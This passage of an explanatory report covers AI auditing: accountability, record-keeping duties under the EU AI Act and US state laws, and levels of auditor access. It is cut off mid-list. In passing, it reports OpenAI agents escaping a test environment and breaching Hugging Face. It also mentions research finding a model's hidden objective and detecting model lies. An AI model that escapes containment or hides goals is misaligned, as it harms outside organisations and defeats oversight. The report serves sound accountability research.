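# Records, Access and Publication Rights for AI Auditors

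## What an audit needs before it can hold anyone to account

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims, standards or laws, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Auditors may examine a program that ranks job applicants, a chatbot, or a company's procedure for deciding when a new model is safe to release. Legislators in New York City, California and the European Union have begun to require audits or related assessments (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Further proposals range from audits of particular uses to evaluators who work inside AI companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, surveyed these proposals in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) and warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more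 than it protects people.

Writers disagree about how independent an auditor must be. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) reserves "audit" for independent evaluations. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) accepts a company's own employees as auditors if they work apart from the team that built the system. However, it requires an audit to have a named target, expectations to measure that target against, and the aim of accountability. Its survey therefore excludes papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract.

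A capability evaluation measures only what a model can do. An evaluator might find that a model breaks into a test network in 30% of attempts. That figure becomes part of an audit when somebody compares it with a commitment, such as a company's written promise to add safeguards above a certain score, and concludes whether the company kept its promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and includes both in its audits. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests models in partnership with leading AI companies, has similarly cautioned against treating those tests as meaningful oversight.

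A company's own disclosure, such as the safety report that accompanies a new model, differs from an audit in who makes the judgement. The company picks the tests and the wording, and it decides what to leave out. Brundage and colleagues note that company statements may rest on extensive internal access but come from an interested party, while outsiders may have no stake in the result but too little access to judge the risk.

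### Three kinds of auditor

Internal auditors are employees who examine their employer's own systems and practices. They can see a product before launch, talk candidly with the engineers and ask for repairs while they are still cheap. But they depend on the employer for time, budget and permission to share what they find. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations, and adds that company lawyers may resist written records because investigators might later demand them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, and how Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

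A contracted auditor is an outside person or body that examines a company under an agreement with it, paid or unpaid. The agreement can give the auditor access to documents, staff and unreleased products. It can also give the company a say over the questions and the report. HireVue, which sells software that assesses video interviews, hired the audit firm ORCAA and published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement first. Academic researchers who audited pymetrics, another hiring company, made their contract and protocol public. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered results. The contract let the company edit the findings only to protect proprietary information, and it did not count the findings themselves as proprietary. Raji and colleagues still object that pymetrics helped to frame the questions.

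Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may work no differently from a self-audit if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few obligations afterwards. A two-year randomised trial that they cite supports this concern about independence: environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did.

Independent researchers test systems without an agreement with the company. Academics, journalists and campaign groups do most of this work, and they choose their own questions and publish what they like. Gender Shades, an outside audit of facial recognition, led to improvements in commercial products. Before it, the US standards institute NIST had not measured demographic differences in its regular facial recognition tests. But outsiders usually have to wait until a product is on sale and then test the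 public version. They may not notice when the company changes it, and some face legal threats.

These labels vary between authors. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract "internal", which includes ORCAA as well as employees. Others use the terms first, second and third party.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The word is often used more loosely, to mean little more than good conduct.

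Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who include consequences, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He requires only that a sanction be possible, and he counts informal consequences such as a ruined reputation.

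In an AI audit, the company is the actor. The auditor can question and judge, but can seldom fine anyone or take a product off the market. Bovens observes that public audit offices, too, often expose waste and suggest improvements but leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. NTIA accordingly classes evaluations as "inputs" to accountability, with the consequences usually coming from regulators, courts and markets.

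### Six conditions

Bovens's definition can be turned into a list of practical requirements. A company can hardly give a reliable account of conduct that nobody recorded, and an auditor cannot check that account against records the company keeps to itself. Serious questioning also means trying the system out. Companies dispute findings, sometimes long after the event, so the proof has to survive. Judgement and consequences then require somebody with power to learn of the findings and use them. An audit can therefore hold a company to account only if:

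1. a record exists of how the system was built, changed and used;
2. the auditor can see that record;
3. the auditor can test the system;
4. the auditor keeps the evidence behind the conclusions;
5. the findings reach a body with power over the company;
6. that body acts.

An invented example shows what each one contributes. A retail chain buys a hiring tool that scores every application and rejects the low scorers before a recruiter sees them. Several applicants in their late fifties suspect that the tool marks them down for their age. The application form asks for their year of graduation, though not their date of birth. An auditor sets out to check whether the tool complies with age discrimination law.

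Suppose first that everything works. The vendor's logs show that the tool passed 3,200 of the 8,000 applicants under 55 (40%) and 400 of the 2,000 older ones (20%). The older group's pass rate is half the younger group's, well short of the four-fifths that auditors of hiring tools often use as a yardstick. Age may not have caused the gap, since the older applicants may have differed in other ways. So the auditor resubmits 200 rejected applications from older people unchanged, and all 200 fail again. Then the auditor changes only the graduation year, to a recent one, and 90 pass. The auditor saves the logs, the test applications and the tool's version number, and sends a report to the regulator. The regulator makes the vendor drop the question and the chain reconsider the people it turned away.

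If a vendor deletes rejected applications after thirty days and keeps no history of its software, an auditor can still test today's version, but cannot say how many people the software rejected last year or whether it treated them the same way. Gaps like this are common. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), people in the industry tend to regard documentation as slow, optional work.

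If the logs exist but the auditor cannot see them, the vendor may offer 500 applications of its own choosing, in which young and old applicants do equally well. The auditor cannot tell from that sample what happened to the other 9,500. Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which found that the audits had missed several major violations. The study attributed this partly to managers who had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

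An auditor who has the full logs but no permission to test is in a better position, though still a weak one. The vendor replies that the older applicants more often lacked a required certificate. The auditor can compare people with the same certificates, if the logs list them, but the vendor can always suggest some further difference. Resubmitting the applications would settle the matter without access to the model's inner workings. Other questions require varying levels of access. In 2026, autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigators faced a similar limit, because they could not query the main model involved.

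Evidence can also disappear after a sound test. Suppose the auditor deletes the test applications when the contract ends, and the vendor then replaces the tool. If the vendor's lawyers argue six months later that the auditor made a mistake, nobody can repeat the test because the old version is gone. As Brundage and colleagues point out, AI systems change so often that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Saved evidence may therefore be the only record of how an earlier version behaved.

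In the next case, the contract lets the vendor block the report. The vendor reads the report, blocks it, and quietly stops scoring applicants on graduation year. Future applicants are treated more fairly, but the 1,600 older people the tool already rejected never learn what happened, and no regulator or court asks the vendor to explain itself.

Finally, an audit can fail because its report reaches a regulator that has no staff to pursue it, or whose powers cover employers but not software vendors. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, alongside work by journalists, law firms and others, and found that only a subset of audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Academics rarely attached demands for concrete change to their findings. Foxglove, a legal non-profit that takes cases to court, had more visible results, including the withdrawal of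 the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual had used to grade British school-leavers. The comparison is rough, because impact is hard to measure and some academic audits took years to have any, but it fits the view that a finding needs somebody with the will and the power to act on it.

A real case closely resembles the hiring example, although it began with an applicant rather than an auditor. A woman applied to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, with her real birth date, and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sued. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged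 60 or over, and that the software had rejected more than 200 people this way. The company denied the allegations but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000. *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the deal. The applicant needed no access to the software because she could change the decisive input herself. But her two applications could not have shown how many others the software had rejected, and they would have changed little without an agency that could sue.

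### Public information and unpublished audits

Making companies publish what they know is not enough to hold them to account. Bovens calls open information a very important prerequisite of accountability but not a form of it, because publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the material. There are also limits to what a company can publish. The vendor in the example could truthfully announce that its tool never asks for an applicant's age, and no reader would guess the effect of the graduation year. The logs that reveal this effect contain thousands of people's job applications, which the vendor has good reason not to put online. Brundage and colleagues make the same case for the most advanced AI systems, where many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can read such material on the public's behalf.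 Verma and colleagues treat auditability as separate from transparency, because a system can be closed to the public and still open to systematic examination if the documents, data and logs are available to the examiner.

Companies can also use published results selectively. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a test method that it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected its pictures of faces. Using audits to appear accountable without being accountable is called "audit-washing", a term that *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) adopts from Birhane and colleagues.

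Unpublished audits can still be useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Whether a confidential audit also holds anyone to account depends on who reads it. A report that goes only to the product team is just advice, while one that goes to the board lets directors hold managers to account but leaves the company answerable to nobody outside. A confidential report to a regulator that can question and punish the company meets Bovens's definition of accountability, though the public has to trust the regulator to act.

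As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Much then depends on who decides what to remove. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

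## The records that AI companies must keep

An auditor who arrives after something has gone wrong has to work from what the company recorded at the time. Each kind of record answers a different question. In the invented hiring example, the vendor's tool marked older applicants down by scoring them on their graduation year. An auditor of that tool would look for these records:

| Record | Question it answers | In the hiring example |
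|---|---|---|
| Design decisions | Why did the company build the system this way? | Who proposed using the graduation year, and whether anyone objected |
| Data provenance | Where did the training data come from, and whom does it describe? | Whether the vendor trained the tool on a workforce with few people over 55 |
| Training and test results | What did the company know about performance? | Whether the vendor compared pass rates by age before the launch |
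| Versions | Which system was running on a given day? | Whether the tool that rejected someone in March is the one on sale in October |
| Logs | What did the system do in a particular case? | The inputs, score and outcome for each of the 10,000 applicants |
| Incidents | What went wrong, and when did the company find out? | The first complaint from an older applicant, and the vendor's reply |
| Approvals | Who accepted the risk? | The manager who released the tool, and the test results that manager had seen |

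Auditors usually need several of these records together. An auditor can conclude little from a low score in a log without knowing which version produced it. If a test report is undated, the auditor cannot tell from it whether managers had seen the result when they approved the release.

### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers began to standardise such records before any law did. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed a questionnaire about each dataset, modelled on the sheets that list an electronic component's operating characteristics. It covers why the dataset's makers created it, whom it describes, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card states what the model is for and gives separate test results for different groups, such as age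 bands, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

Model cards became common, and leading AI companies now publish long ones, often called system cards, with their major models. But the developer decides what to include. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. A card also describes a model at release, so it contains no logs of later use. Cards rarely name the people who approved the launch.

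### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires some of this documentation. Its most detailed record-keeping duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI in certain regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" (the vendor in the hiring example) and the organisation that uses it the "deployer" (the retail chain).

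Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires the provider to explain its main design choices and the reasons for them, describe where the training data came from and how people labelled it, and state how accurate the system is for particular groups. The provider must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe later changes to the system. An auditor could learn from this documentation why the vendor used the graduation year and whether it had compared results by age.

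In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Small and medium-sized companies could already expect a simplified form for the Annex IV information, and the amendment extends that option to "small mid-caps", a class of company with fewer than 750 employees. The Commission has to design the form, and its usefulness to auditors will depend on how much detail it requires. A summary of test results is much easier to produce than the signed reports but much harder to check.

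Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The Act gives a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Vendors of other high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must work out which events are relevant.

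The retention periods differ greatly. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation and quality management papers for ten years after the system goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Data protection law can change that minimum.

The public sees none of these files. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, can demand the documentation, logs, training data and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the files, but under the amended Article 77 they must go through the market surveillance authority. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so it is quite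 possible that nobody outside the company will read the files unless an authority asks for them.

These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Systems on the market before their start date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could sell it to new private customers for years without writing an Annex IV file.

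### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 53 already applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, it has required them to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to cover the model's architecture and size, the design choices and their rationale, the type and origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. Annex XII describes a shorter version for companies that build on the model. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to produce either document unless the model poses systemic risk.

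The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate the model, document attempts to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, and record and report serious incidents. Annex XI also requires them to describe the evaluations and their results.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. One provider can therefore face different deadlines for two models, so it helps to record carefully when each version first became available, as the website Compliance Hub points out.

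The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release. Those whose models pose systemic risk also write a safety framework and a report on each model. They keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and incident records for at least five, and they track key decisions about risk. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

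| Record | Who writes or keeps it | Who may demand it | Minimum retention | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 10 years after the system goes on the market | No |
| Logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | The same authorities | 6 months | No |
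| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Model provider | AI Office, national authorities | 10 years after release, under the Code | No |
| Information for companies building on the model | Model provider | Those companies, AI Office | 10 years after release, under the Code | At the provider's choice |
| Summary of training content | Model provider | Anyone can read it | No fixed period | Yes |
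| Descriptions of evaluations and safeguards | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | 10 years after release, under the Code | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Serious incident records | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 5 years, under the Code | No |

An auditor who works for neither the company nor an authority has no right under these provisions to see anything but the public summary.

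### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model (Article 93). The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

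The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model, to require access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint independent experts, after checking whether they had contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months.

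The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems. It now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. They can also order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order can preserve logs that the company could otherwise lawfully delete after six months, but it cannot recover logs already deleted.

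Most hiring vendors fall outside that arrangement and will answer to national authorities, which can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

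### The first requests

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers when those fall short. That approach was tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, 高 reports.

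On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Some requests concerned safety. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had not joined the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

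OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about incidents in which their models gained access to outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. In November the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and an open letter urging the EU to follow them with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

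The Commission was still gathering information in late November, so it is too early to judge whether the powers work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that early proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, brought no fines in the first year but led platforms to take compliance more seriously. Checking technical answers from 30 companies also requires enough staff, and Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

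### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The statute addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and would impose no duties on a vendor of hiring software.

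A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, uses outside evaluators and manages models inside the company. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, in which a large developer summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. A system card can serve as the report.

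Developers report some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these submissions.

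SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the law's only retention period, and it covers the redacted passages but not test outputs, logs or earlier versions of a model. The law does not expressly entitle anyone to demand the unredacted text, so the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or go to court to obtain it.

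The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The listed violations are a company's failure to publish or transmit a required document, make truthful statements about risk, report an incident or follow its own framework. Destroying the unredacted text is not listed, though a prosecutor might argue that it makes the published document non-compliant.

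New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to auditors than California's SB 53. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of the bill with text close to SB 53, including its requirements for a framework, a transparency report and the retention of redacted material. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also set up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

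Supporters see these laws as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify it, though it acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But public bodies can verify only the evidence that has been kept, and SB 53 does little to ensure that companies keep it.

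### What companies disclose to the public

Independent researchers depend on what companies choose or are required to publish. The best-known measure of this disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have produced since 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which has new indicators and stricter standards for some of the old ones.

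The researchers ask each company for a report on its main model. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition supplied one. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave AI companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above 37 in 2023. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Stricter indicators probably explain part of the decline, but companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

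Training data remained one of the weakest areas. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, including its size and architecture. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers to document this information for the AI Office, so European officials can now obtain information that the public cannot. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects to the wider trend of companies and legislators favouring private disclosure.

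A high score on the Index shows only that a company has disclosed a lot. Without access to internal records, an outsider can rarely establish whether the disclosures are true.

### Where compliance documents fall short

If the hiring tool went on sale in 2028 and the vendor fully complied with the AI Act, an auditor working for a national authority would receive a good account of how the vendor designed and tested the tool, far more than a model card usually provides. The signed test reports would show whether the vendor had looked for age bias before the launch and who had vouched for the result.

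The logs are a bigger problem. Article 12 does not clearly require the vendor to store every application with its score, so the log might contain only errors, software updates and the times of use. An auditor could not use such a log to resubmit rejected applications or compare the pass rates of older and younger people. Even a complete log could be deleted after six months, and in the iTutorGroup case, the EEOC sued in May 2022 over rejections from 2020.

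Privacy rules can also require companies to delete evidence that an auditor needs. The amended AI Act lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when other data would not be sufficient. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects the people in the dataset, but an auditor who doubts the company's bias test may be unable to repeat it. The company must still record why it needed the data. Age is not in this category of sensitive data, so the hiring auditor would not have this problem.

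The provider of an Annex III system can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. It must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, so outsiders can see that a company claimed the exemption but not why. An authority can still request the full assessment.

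The main weakness in the records for the most advanced models is that companies describe their own tests. SB 53 requires only summaries in a transparency report. The EU's Code calls for detailed descriptions of the evaluations, but these may omit failed attempts or the prompts needed to repeat the tests. An auditor checking whether a model stayed below a danger threshold needs the raw outputs and the exact version tested. The AI Office can ask for this material, provided the company still has it.

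### The cost of keeping records

Companies object that documentation takes engineers away from their work, and that small firms suffer most. The available evidence supports the second complaint better than the first. In their 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, written for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the proposed requirements would cost about €29,000 for a typical high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop. Documentation and record-keeping made up about €4,400 of that, less than 3% of the development cost. Human oversight and work on accuracy and robustness cost several times as much.

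A company without a quality management system would face a much larger bill. Renda and colleagues estimate that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. A large manufacturer probably has such a system already, but a start-up with one product may not. In response, the Omnibus lets more small companies meet parts of this duty in a simpler way. All these figures are forecasts based on a draft of the law, and nobody can measure the real cost until the high-risk duties apply.

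Expense is a weak argument against keeping records for companies that earn more than $500 million a year. Their evaluations already produce digital results, and keeping those results costs little compared with training the model. IBM's score of 95 also suggests that a large company can publish most of what the Transparency Index covers, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies score higher on average. The legal caution that Bogen described may be a stronger motive than expense for keeping fewer records.

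Keeping ten years of job applications in logs would create a tempting target for thieves and seriously intrude on the applicants, most of whom will never complain. A vendor could reduce these risks by storing names separately, keeping a random sample of cases for longer, and suspending deletion as soon as somebody files a complaint. The AI Act's six-month minimum permits these measures but doesn't require them.

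## The access auditors get and how much they need

An auditor can learn from records what a company did and when, but how far the auditor may look inside the system is a separate question. In the hiring example, the auditor exposed the effect of the graduation year by resubmitting applications, without seeing how the software worked. An auditor who asks whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon, or whether it lies to its users, may need to see much more. Companies are reluctant to allow this because a thief or a competitor could use the same access.

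### Kinds of access

Most current AI models are neural networks. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The model passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer produces intermediate values called activations. The last layer gives a score or probability to each possible output.

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each word or the activations of some layers. White-box access opens the whole model and lets the auditor fine-tune it (train it further). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access for everything around the model, such as documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results.

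| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the system answered the inputs the auditor tried | Whether other inputs bring out worse behaviour, and why |
| Grey-box | How close the model came to a different answer, and whether its internal values fit its output | What the hidden parts would have revealed |
| White-box | Whether strong attacks or further training bring out hidden abilities, and which internal processes drive a behaviour | Whether the company runs the same model for its customers |
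| Documents and data | Whether the company's methods were sound, and where a problem began | Whether the documents describe what really happened |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written policy | What staff don't know or won't say |
| Records of the company's computing use | Whether the company trained models it has not disclosed | What it did with computers missing from the records |

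Auditors also need enough time and their own computing power to run tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time as separate things to negotiate. The paper reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more than 20 working days, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix their mistakes and rerun the tests.

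Black-box access also varies in quality. Outsiders who test the public version of a chatbot may see only refusals, and cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to use it. A company can switch off the filters around the model, show evaluators the model's written reasoning, or give them a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. Query limits matter too, because evaluators cannot reliably estimate how often something happens from a handful of attempts.

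Papers define the colour labels differently. Casper and colleagues count word probabilities as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include the closely related raw scores in black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. A business that deploys another company's model typically has this kind of access. If a contract grants "grey-box access" without listing what that includes, the auditor could receive something quite different from what the tests require.

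Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and information as a common vocabulary. They pair black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access with substantial information for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for the largest changes. They also match these levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the term.

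### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access produces concrete evidence about the system, works for any design, lets the auditor repeat a query as often as necessary, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more access.

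Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. They compare a black-box audit to judging a piece of software without being able to read or change its code. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction. They have to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers. Test data can also share the flaws of the training data, in which case testing won't reveal them.

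An auditor with black-box access, who can only query a system and see its outputs, cannot study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that the company could remove. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its internal reasoning is biased.

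White-box access gives the auditor better tools for these problems. Gradients show how small changes to an input would alter the output, so an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes push the model towards a harmful answer. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Interpretability methods, which trace how a model arrives at its output, can help explain a failure. The auditor can then use documents and training data to find the decision that caused it.

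Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, whose business depends on access to models. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Their own paper shows which techniques each kind of access makes possible, but it does not measure how much better the resulting audit is. The experiments that Goyal and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. In another comparison, lie detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than those that did not.

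### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, tried to measure the gain directly. They also asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or more computing power. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as the difference between two groups' pass rates.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error of the estimate.
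3. Build a "probe", a small neural network that plays the part of the auditor. It receives whatever the auditor could see and produces a finding.
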